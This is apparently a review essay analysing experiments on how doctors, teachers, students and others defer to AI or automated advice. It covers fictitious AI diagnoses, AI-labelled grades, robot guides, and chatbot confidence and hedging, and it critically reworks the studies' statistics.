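Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested how well 259 primary care physicians and medical students in Sweden diagnosed ear infections. The participants looked at 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each and chose one of three diagnoses for each photograph. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with diagnostic probabilities that appeared to come from an AI system. One of the researchers had made up these probabilities so that the most probable diagnosis was right for 18 photographs and wrong for three.

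| Clinical experience | AI right: alone | AI right: with AI | AI wrong: alone | AI wrong: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% | 83% | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 64% | 81% | 40% | 24% |
| 6–10 years | 67% | 83% | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% | 87% | 56% | 36% |
| All | 67% | 83% | 41% | 25% |

With the AI's advice, people's accuracy was 58 points higher on the photographs the AI got right than on the three it got wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 16 points and right advice raised it by 16. The other 26 points were already present in the first round of answers, because the three photographs were harder. Without that round, a reader might attribute the whole gap to wrong advice.

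Participants who initially disagreed with the AI were not good at telling when it was right. When it contradicted a correct answer, they changed to a wrong one in 174 of 322 cases (54%). When it contradicted a wrong answer, they changed to the correct one in 784 of 1,530 cases (51%). Some of these changes were unrelated to the advice, since participants changed from a correct answer to a wrong one 9% of the time even when the AI agreed with them.

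The participants would have been more accurate if they had always followed the AI. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with its help, but the AI alone was right on 86% of the photographs. The participants did not know this figure and could not have worked it out from the photographs. They also had no other evidence, such as a test of how well the eardrum moved, so their 174 harmful changes are commission errors but not clear examples of automation bias.

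### Task skill as partial protection

In both these experiments, the most experienced doctors were the most accurate when the advice was wrong. Yet in the Swedish study their accuracy fell by 20 points, slightly more than the students' 18, and they stayed ahead because their accuracy had been higher to begin with. They did keep a larger share of their original accuracy, about 64% compared with the students' 49%, and Hedman and colleagues concluded that the AI misled less experienced participants more often. Skill may therefore help mainly because skilled doctors start with more right answers, and only partly because they are more willing to defend them.

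Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found a much larger difference between beginners and experts. Their software underlined behaviours in a child's medical notes that matched the criteria for autism, then suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees never reached the right diagnosis, while fully trained clinicians did so 67% of the time. When it was right, trainees were correct in 69% of cases and fully trained clinicians in 56%. But only 21 clinicians took part, and none saw more than one wrong suggestion, so a few different answers could have changed the result greatly.

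In Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment, more experienced participants also relied less on AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. The 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. In each session, they had limited time for half of the images.

The researchers distinguished automation bias from anchoring, the pull of the first figure a person sees. They counted automation bias when an expert gave up a correct estimate because of wrong AI advice, which happened in about 7% of cases. Anchoring can occur without such a reversal, because an expert may move toward the AI's figure without adopting it. They measured anchoring with a statistical model that treats the final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate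 had nearly as much influence as the expert's own. If an expert first said 40% and the AI said 60%, this kind of average would be a little under 50%.

This is probably not a bias. The original experiments on anchoring used irrelevant numbers, so any movement toward them was a mistake. The AI's estimate was relevant, and by the usual benchmark an equally good adviser should get about half the weight. The AI also improved the experts' performance overall. The 7% figure is better evidence of harm, though it does not prove bias.

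### When outcomes contradict the machine

Doctors might learn to correct a bad system if they could see what happened to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 105 physicians. Each treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease, after reading that an AI system had classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians chose whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether that patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in each group 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

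The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high-sensitivity" patients and 56% of the "low-sensitivity" patients. At the end, they rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the high-sensitivity group and 51 for the low-sensitivity group.

The physicians' own decisions made the labels look more accurate than they were. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 high-sensitivity patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, only because more of them had received the drug. A physician who counted recoveries would see the AI's prediction come true. To detect the error, the physician would have to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients. The average physician left only about three high-sensitivity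 patients untreated, which is too few for a useful comparison.

The physicians may have been somewhat less unreasonable than the results suggest. With so few patients, the recovery rates of treated patients in the two groups could easily differ by 14 points by chance. Someone who began with good reason to believe the labels could reasonably keep some of that belief after 60 cases. But the experimenters had told the physicians nothing about the system's accuracy, and a physician who wanted to test the labels could have treated both groups alike.

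In a second experiment, the drug did nothing for anyone. The physicians still generally trusted the labels and failed to realise that the drug was useless. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern among members of the public. Medical training was of little help because the disease was invented, so the physicians had no knowledge of it to check the labels against.

Clinicians often accepted wrong AI advice despite immediate feedback in a pilot study by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians accepted or rejected an AI recommendation for each of 21 fictional patients. After every decision, they learned whether the recommendation had been correct and won or lost points. The first four recommendations were correct, but 11 of the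 21 were wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. Their trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the session.

The participants did use some judgment. About 66% of their decisions were right, whereas someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 48% of the time. A nurse can't tell from feedback about one patient whether the advice about the next is correct, so even a participant who had learned that the system was poor had to work out which recommendations to reject.

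### Why the results differ

Part of the variation comes from how researchers count. The 7% in the pathology study is a share of all cases, and Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier medical studies with equivalent figures between 6% and 11%. By the same measure, the rate in the Swedish ear study was only 3% (174 harmful changes in 5,439 diagnoses), but those changes were 54% of the cases where the AI contradicted a correct answer. Skitka's 65% is a share of all wrong instructions, whatever the students would have done without them.

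People also seem to rely on some systems much less than on others. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper et al., 2025) found that 223 dermatologists made little use of AI advice, and other experiments have found that radiologists gave AI too little weight. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have scored considerably higher if they had adopted its answers.

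The difficulty of checking may explain some of this. A dermatologist can quickly form a view of a skin lesion from a photograph and compare it with the machine's, while a nurse who is unsure of a diagnosis may have no firm view to compare. But Skitka's students needed only to glance at a gauge to check the aid, and they still often followed it, perhaps because the joystick task kept them busy and made even that check difficult.

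Time pressure has less consistent effects. When the pathologists had to hurry, they relied more on the AI's figures. They did not abandon correct estimates more often, but when they did, their errors were larger. Mosier describes a later study in which pilots diagnosed faults from conflicting information. When they had time, they responded to the conflict by checking more. Under pressure they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. Other researchers have found that people rely on automation less when time is short. Whether time pressure increases or reduces reliance may depend on whether it is quicker to read the machine's answer or to act on one's own first impression.

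Experience helps most when it is relevant to the question. It can help a radiologist recognise that a suggested rating is wrong, but gives a physician little advantage with an invented disease. It can also do harm, since Mosier suggests that it leads pilots to see what they expect, which may be why some remembered signs of a fire that were never there.

Early experience of the system could explain some of the remaining variation. A run of correct answers, like the ten that opened the mammogram study, should increase deference, and an obvious early mistake should reduce it, as research on algorithm aversion suggests. But every radiologist in that study saw the same opening run, so it cannot show how much difference the run made. A proper test would randomly assign some radiologists to see the first error immediately and others to see it later. Comparisons between studies cannot isolate the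 effects of the other explanations either, because the dermatologists and the radiologists differed in specialty, task and system, and any of these could account for the gap.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

Most of these experiments used simulated systems, and nobody's health depended on the answers. A doctor with a real patient might check more carefully, or might be too busy to check at all. The doctor would also have the patient's history and test results, and could seek a second opinion. The Swedish participants had only a photograph and the same two-sentence note each time, about a toddler with earache and a cold.

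Errors were also unusually frequent. Advice was wrong for 14% of the photographs in the ear study, 30% of the mammograms after the opening run, and 52% of the cases in the study of nurses and physicians. Frequent errors give participants more chances to notice that a system is poor, so people may defer even more to one that is seldom wrong. They also make the system look more harmful overall than a more accurate one would be. In the ear study, right advice raised accuracy by as much as wrong advice lowered it. If those effects stayed the same, the AI would improve overall accuracy whenever it was right more than half the time. It added 11 points when it was right 86% of the time, and would add nearly 16 if it were right 99% of the time.

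Large trials in real clinics measure the overall effect of AI support. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found a precancerous growth in 54.8% of those examined with computer-aided detection, compared with 40.4% of those examined without it. The evidence that reliance on AI can harm diagnosis comes from smaller or less rigorous studies, including one in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

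These results are compatible, because a system can improve care overall while still misleading doctors in the cases it gets wrong. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee MRIs. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors to automation bias, which would be a little under 2% of all readings.

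## Experiments that change who is said to be giving the advice

The radiologists who accepted wrong ratings from a supposed AI system might have accepted the same ratings from a colleague. To find out how much the machine matters, researchers can give all participants the same advice but tell some that it came from a person and others that it came from a machine. If the two groups respond differently, the label caused the difference. These experiments test status more directly than any others, but a label can also change how accurate people expect the advice to be.

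### A doctor on the telephone

In a well-known 1966 study of professional authority that involved no machine, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling had an unknown caller telephone 22 hospital nurses, claim to be a doctor and order 20 mg of a drug for a patient. Hofling's team had invented the drug, Astroten, and it was not on the hospital's approved list. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, the dose was twice the daily maximum on the label. The caller promised to sign for the drug later, although official guidelines forbade nurses to act on such an order. Twenty-one of the 22 would have given the drug if the researchers hadn't stopped them.

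The nurses in Hofling's study may have complied more because doctors had power over them than because they believed the order was right. A nurse could suspect that the dose was wrong and still prepare it, because a doctor could make trouble for a nurse who refused. The study also had no comparison group that got the same order from someone who wasn't a doctor, so it can't show how much the title mattered. In a 1977 follow-up, Rank and Jacobson used a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues, and most did not comply.

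### Expert and novice machines

Researchers can also vary a machine's stated expertise. In *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, Madhavan (2005) had people screen airline luggage with advice from a human or an automated aid, and described each adviser as a novice or an expert. Some advisers were accurate and others were not. Madhavan and the psychologist Douglas Wiegmann published this line of research in 2007.

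People depended more on a "novice" machine than on a "novice" human. But when "expert" machines made errors, people's reliance on them dropped significantly compared with their reliance on "expert" humans. This fits the perfect automation schema, since an impressive title may raise expectations of a machine and so make its mistakes more damaging. Participants still reported more trust in the automation than in the humans throughout.

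Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn (2019), in *Who's the real expert here?*, borrowed this way of describing advisers and found a preference for humans. Participants chose routes for a military convoy through an area with roadside bombs and insurgents, with advice from a human and a machine at the same time. They trusted the human more unless the machine was described as having far greater expertise. People may judge a machine more harshly when they can compare it directly with a person, but the two experiments also used very different tasks.

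### A robot in a fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot with an official title and a poor record. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

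While the volunteers were in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot, now lit with red lights, directed people to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed it, although half had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up studies, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not take the safe route they had come in by.

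The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure". Their experiment doesn't test that explanation, because every robot had the same title and nobody had a human guide. They varied the robot's record, but everyone followed the robot, so they could not detect any smaller effect the record might have had. Participants may have thought that a robot could be bad at finding a conference room and still know where the emergency exits were. Some may have guessed that smoke in a university study was staged. Urgency probably mattered too, since people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

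### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) included the human comparison that the robot study lacked. The researchers showed 1,339 teachers across Greece a student's work in the teacher's own subject, with a checklist that labelled each of five answers correct or incorrect. The work already had a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed either to a colleague or to an AI grader.

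The mark, a 5, was always wrong. It was too harsh in one version, where the student had four correct answers worth 8 points, and too lenient in the other, where the student had only one, worth 2 points. The researchers assigned the version and the label at random. Each teacher then marked the work, and the researchers measured the gap between that mark and the fair one. The gap was 3 points if the teacher kept the 5 and 0 if the teacher fully corrected it.

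| Fair mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the 5 is harsh) | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 2 (the 5 is lenient) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the gap was 22% larger, based on the difference adjusted for the teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds. The unadjusted averages differ by 14%.

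The effect on the student is modest by either calculation. Assuming no teacher went above the fair mark, the average mark was about 6.6 when the 5 came from a colleague and 6.4 when it came from the AI. The shortfall from the fair mark under the colleague label was more than four-fifths of the shortfall under the AI label. No group marked the work without seeing a 5, so it is unclear how much of the shared shortfall the 5 caused. Some teachers may have thought that one wrong answer in five deserved a larger penalty.

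The additional gap under the AI label is still good evidence of automation bias. The teachers had the checklist and could work out the fair mark by counting, without relying on either grader, yet they corrected less of the error when it was attributed to the AI.

For lenient marks, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes effects larger than the one for harsh marks. An analysis that combined both versions gives better evidence that the direction of the error matters, because the AI label widened the gap significantly more for harsh marks than for lenient ones. The average gap for lenient marks was 1.8 or 1.9 points, so well over half of the 3-point error remained, although the paper describes teachers as returning to the fair grade.

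### Did the teachers think the AI was more able?

After giving their marks, the teachers rated the grader's ability, intent, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. For harsh marks, they attribute about 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. The shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers calculated them separately and the ratings overlap.

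They argue that teachers let a harsh AI's mark stand because they saw the AI as competent. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Rigissa Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The paper also cites Teresa Amabile's *Brilliant but cruel* (1983), a study of how people perceive negative evaluators.

The ratings don't fit this explanation well. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, although the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. A mediated effect is the product of two links, here from the label to perceived ability and from perceived ability to the gap. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, the product can be positive only if teachers who thought less of the grader corrected it less, which is the opposite of what the researchers propose. Adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds is unlikely to reverse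 the first link, because the researchers assigned the labels at random.

The averages better fit another explanation, that a colleague may have lost credibility by being harsh while the AI did not. Teachers thought more highly of a lenient colleague than of a harsh one, but their opinion of the AI hardly depended on the mark it gave. They might blame a colleague's harshness on mood or temperament, for example, and assume that a machine was following rules. The experiment did not test this. The teachers also gave their ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made, and Goulas and colleagues describe the mediation results as only suggestive.

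### Which teachers deferred most

For harsh marks, the AI label widened the gap by 0.44 to 0.53 points among teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, humanities teachers, and those who considered themselves highly skilled with technology. The effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology.

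The contrast between these groups is less certain than it looks, because an effect can be significant in one group but not in another even when the difference between the groups is not significant. Goulas and colleagues advise caution for this reason. The confidence intervals for younger and older teachers also overlap. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference, although prestige theory predicts that newcomers will defer most.

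The researchers suggest that humanities teachers may be more open to a machine's advice because marking in their subjects leaves more room for judgment, but the checklist in this exercise removed most of that room. If the difference is real, these teachers may have applied a habit from their ordinary marking where it was not warranted.

### Danish physicians and a urine test

In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) found that an AI label made advice less influential. They asked 372 primary care physicians in Denmark to assess six fictional patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each patient, the physicians estimated the probability of an infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated the probability again. Some believed the result came from an AI tool, and others believed it came from a dipstick, a common urine test.

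The researchers gave both sources the same accuracy. Each would detect 80% of infections and correctly clear 60% of patients who didn't have one. Suppose a physician initially thinks an infection is 50% likely. Out of 100 such patients, 40 of the 50 with an infection will test positive, and so will 20 of the 50 without one. A positive result should therefore raise the estimate to 67% (40 out of 60). A negative result should lower it to 25% (10 out of 40), so the negative result is more informative.

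The physicians moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 7.6 points less after an AI result, a reduction of 41%. Much of the difference came from physicians who largely ignored the AI. About 34% of those with the AI tool moved their estimates by less than three points for most of their patients, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick.

The physicians who did use the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick, but they gave its negative results too little weight. Huang and colleagues think this is because physicians learn in training that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection, but have no such rule for a new AI tool. Across the whole sample, physicians were 38% less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick, so scepticism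 about the AI led to more antibiotics for patients whose results pointed away from infection.

Some of this caution could have been reasonable. The AI tool used the patient's medical history, and the physicians had already considered parts of it, such as other illnesses and current prescriptions, in their first estimates. Giving the tool's result full weight would have counted that evidence twice.

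But the physicians probably did not reason this way, because they failed to make a similar adjustment later in the experiment. Huang and colleagues showed them AI and dipstick results together and told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account. Those physicians moved their estimates about as far as physicians who believed the two results were independent. In one comparison, adding a positive dipstick result that the AI had already used nearly doubled antibiotic prescriptions.

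The Danish and Greek results are compatible because the researchers compared the AI with different things. The teachers compared the AI's mark with a colleague's, and the physicians compared its prediction with a test they used routinely. The physicians also had accuracy figures and made an initial estimate, whereas the teachers saw the wrong mark before choosing their own.

In both Denmark and Greece, people who were more comfortable with technology seem to have been influenced more by the AI. Danish physicians who used the AI tended to work in clinics that held more consultations by email and video, and technologically confident teachers in Greece deferred more to a harsh AI mark. The AI's influence helped when its advice was informative and did harm when it was wrong. Knowing about generative AI, however, did not predict whether a Danish physician would use the tool.

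### ChatGPT, fellow students and linguists

*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) compares advice from AI with advice from ordinary people and from specialists. In a laboratory experiment, students read news articles that mixed human writing with text from GPT-2, an early language model. They estimated how much of each article a human had written, saw an estimate from either ChatGPT or other students, and could then revise their own. The students gave more weight to ChatGPT's advice than to their peers'.

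Fu and Hanaki later ran an additional experiment in which linguists gave some of the advice. Students relied on the linguists more than on their peers. They relied on the linguists less than students had relied on ChatGPT in the main experiment, but more than students relied on ChatGPT in the additional one. The researchers suggest that students' beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI writing changed between the two experiments. If so, the effect of labelling the source of advice may not hold from one year to the next.

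Each source supplied its own estimates, and ChatGPT's were better than the students', so the experiment did not test the effect of the label alone. People may have given ChatGPT more weight partly because its numbers seemed more plausible. Students were also more likely to use advice that was far from their first estimate, but those who used it moved a smaller share of the way toward it. Two advisers with equal status could therefore get different weights just because one gave estimates further from the students' own. To separate the label from the content, the researchers would have had to show some students ChatGPT's estimates under their peers' name.

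### Why the same label can help or hurt

Before ChatGPT, researchers had already found that people sometimes resist advice from algorithms and sometimes favour it. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported algorithm aversion among people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite effect, which they called algorithm appreciation. They found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

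The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants lost confidence after seeing the algorithm make mistakes, while people in a typical labelling experiment know only the adviser's label. Madhavan's luggage screeners showed both tendencies in one study. They favoured the machine when it had a low rank, but reacted more strongly against it when it had a high rank and made errors.

In 2021 Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice about chest X-rays, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it had the AI label, but wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy under both labels. A label can therefore change people's opinion of advice without changing how much wrong advice reduces their accuracy.

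The kind of question also matters. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, cited by Fu and Hanaki, found in 2019 that people are more averse to algorithms when a task seems subjective. In Greece, however, humanities teachers appeared to resist an AI grader less than science teachers did, the opposite of what one would expect from that finding. Perhaps the checklist made the exercise seem objective, or people who are unsure how to judge something are more willing to accept any definite answer.

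People can also prefer a machine's help to another person's and still prefer to rely on themselves. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, a 2002 study by Mary Dzindolet's team, reports experiments in which nearly 275 students looked for targets in images with a human or an automated aid. The students tended to rely on themselves, and although they said they favoured automated aids, they were more likely to neglect help from a machine than from a person. Measuring which adviser people prefer may therefore give a different result from measuring whose advice they use.

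### Status or expected accuracy?

None of these experiments fully separates status from expected accuracy. Someone who gives an "expert" more weight than a "novice" may be impressed by the title, or may reasonably infer that experts are right more often. The same problem affects AI labels. A student who thinks ChatGPT is better than classmates at recognising machine-written text has a sensible reason to rely on it, whatever its reputation. Status has an independent effect only if people give more weight to the higher-status of two sources they expect to be equally accurate.

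The Danish experiment comes closest to this standard. The researchers stated the same accuracy for both sources, and physicians responded more strongly when the stated accuracy was higher, so the physicians did not ignore the figures. On average, their own beliefs about the dipstick were slightly less favourable than the stated figures. The effect of the AI label was nearly the same among physicians who had underestimated the dipstick, so an inflated opinion of the familiar test cannot explain it.

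But physicians may have accepted the stated accuracy of a test they knew and doubted that of a hypothetical tool. When asked what they had considered in deciding whether to use the AI, some said they distrusted the tool or its data. One wrote, "I don't trust its validity." The two sources also differed in familiarity and in how easily physicians could understand them, so physicians could have given the AI less weight because of its novelty as much as its status.

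A stronger test would use a single AI system and change only its prestige, for example by telling some participants that it came from a famous laboratory and others that it came from an unknown company. Participants would first see the system's results on enough cases to learn its accuracy, then state how often they expected it to be right. If those who saw the famous name gave the system's advice more weight despite expecting the same accuracy, status would be the most likely explanation. If the difference disappeared, the name had probably worked by changing how accurate people expected the system to be, and showing them its real record might be enough to correct the error.

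## Experiments that change how sure or fluent the machine sounds

People judge advice by how it sounds, as well as by who they're told it comes from. Researchers can test this by keeping an adviser's answers the same and changing how sure the adviser seems. They did this first with human advisers and more recently with chatbots.

### Confident people who turn out to be wrong

The confidence heuristic leads people to believe advisers who sound sure. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, tested what happens when a confident person makes a mistake. Jarrett's *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007) reports that 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either certain or uncertain, and in half of the versions was wrong about when a thief had left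 a room. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither had made a mistake, but less credible when both had.

In a second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. They believed the confident witness more until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they themselves were doing earlier that day, and then they believed the uncertain one more. The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, so people seem to have treated it as evidence of how far they could trust the witness's confidence. In a later paper, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argued that people assume confidence is a good guide to accuracy until they see evidence of how well the two match.

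Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, examined what happens when that evidence is missing. In one experiment, 377 people estimated strangers' weights from photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser. Some advisers were highly confident and others were not, and each was right about either all five photographs or none.

When participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, the weight of advice was 0.82 for accurate advisers and 0.53 for inaccurate ones, and confidence made no significant difference. When they got no feedback, the weight was 0.93 for confident advisers and 0.60 for unconfident ones, regardless of accuracy. Confidence also made people less likely to seek feedback. In a third group, participants could exchange lottery tickets for feedback, and 35% of those with a confident adviser ever did so, compared with 53% of those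 with an unconfident one.

Chatbot users are often in the position of the second or third group. Lack and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 1% of people who saw Google's AI-generated search summaries clicked a link to check them. Some may have checked elsewhere or already known the answer, but those who never check will discover an error only if it causes trouble later.

Feedback that exposes confident errors can also impair people's later decisions about when to rely on a machine. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed people trivia questions with answers from an AI agent named Marvin. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they chose to look it up. They learned the result after each question. When Marvin sounded sure only of its right answers, participants made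 the correct choice 97% of the time. Another group saw Marvin give five confident wrong answers in the first 20 questions. Marvin's confidence matched its accuracy perfectly on the remaining 30, but this group made the correct choice on only 86% of those questions. Each group had just 25 people.

Zhou and colleagues also call the second group overreliant in the first 20 rounds, because its members accepted 81% of the confident answers when only 66% were right. But accepting a confident answer earned about a third of a point on average and looking it up earned nothing, so someone who could not tell which confident answers were wrong would have scored best by accepting them all.

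### What models know and what users think they know

A chatbot would mislead people less if its wording reflected its chance of being right. Language models calculate probabilities for possible answers, but users don't normally see them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these probabilities with users' own estimates of how likely the answers were to be right. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

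In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the models' answers and ordinary explanations, then estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, and people's estimates about 59% or 60%. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

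People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, partly because the researchers included many questions that the models were unsure about. GPT-3.5 was therefore right on only 55% of them and PaLM2 on 50%, so even a participant who knew how accurate these models usually are would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

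In the second set, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how much confidence they expressed. People were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" and more confident when it began "I am sure". They were also most confident in long explanations, less so in short ones, and least confident in responses that gave only the answer and a statement of certainty. The extra text didn't help them judge the answers. On the same measure as before, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

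Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the responses in which the two happened to match. People's confidence was then closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at recognising which answers were likely to be wrong. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so knowing that an answer was doubtful was of little use to them. When they rejected a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

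### Hedged medical answers

People who can look for a better answer may benefit more from a warning. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any sources they liked. Most participants also saw answers, half of them wrong, from a fictional AI search engine. Some of this group saw a hedge in half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but...").

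First-person hedges made people less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it, and more likely to answer correctly. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant, but this alone does not prove that first-person wording works better.

The improvement is surprising because the researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges probably helped because the system was right only about half the time, so people had little to lose by looking elsewhere. Suppose that hedges lead people to reject an extra 10% of a machine's wrong answers and an extra 4% of its right ones. If the machine is right half the time, people gain three correct answers per 100 questions. If it is right 90% of the time, they lose between two and three. Hedges on an accurate machine therefore need to appear mainly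 on answers that are likely to be wrong.

### Displayed reasoning

Lack and colleagues argue that the chain of thought many chatbots display can make a wrong answer more persuasive, because it looks like the reasoning of a competent expert. They did not test this with an experiment.

The cited evidence comes from research on other kinds of explanation. In one study, when a medical AI's explanation contradicted known facts, some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, on diagnosing skin conditions, laypeople who saw explanations showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

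Lack and colleagues also point out that the displayed text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Some products show only a summary by a smaller model, or labels such as "analysing". They conclude that people should actively discourage asking models to give users reasons for their answers. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since readers can sometimes find a mistake in a written argument that they would miss in a bare answer. A direct test would show people the same right and wrong answers with and without the reasoning, and measure how often they accepted each. Steyvers and colleagues' finding about length suggests that reasoning would make people more confident without making them better at judging the answers, but the explanations they tested were much shorter than many chains of thought.

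### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Most experiments on deference measure which answer people choose. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, also measured whether people answered at all. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle or the car a character drives, and could always decline to answer.

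Some participants had access to an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose it because it was easy to embed in an online survey and got almost all of these questions wrong. In Study 1a, participants could query the model directly, but about a tenth of the requests failed. In the later studies, they saw its saved answers instead. Participants decided whether to view the AI's answer to each question, except in Study 4, where it appeared automatically.

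In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing if they declined to answer.

| Study | Paid for accuracy? | Declined: no AI | Declined: with AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
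| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Only Study 2 measured confidence. Without payment, average confidence was about 30 out of 100 among people who had no AI and 76 among those who had it. With payment, the figures were 38 and 74. News reports such as *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) give the rise from 30 to 76 alongside the fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, but the two results come from different experiments.

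Unpaid participants with the AI were about as accurate as they would have been if they had simply copied it. Two of the 18 saved answers (a green turtle and a white football kit with blue trim) included something the researchers accepted as correct, so someone who copied every answer would have been right roughly 6% to 11% of the time, depending on how they described the kit. People without the AI could often do better with a sensible guess, because the researchers accepted "a car" as the character's vehicle and green, brown or blue for the turtle. The AI's more specific wrong answers seem to have replaced some of these guesses.

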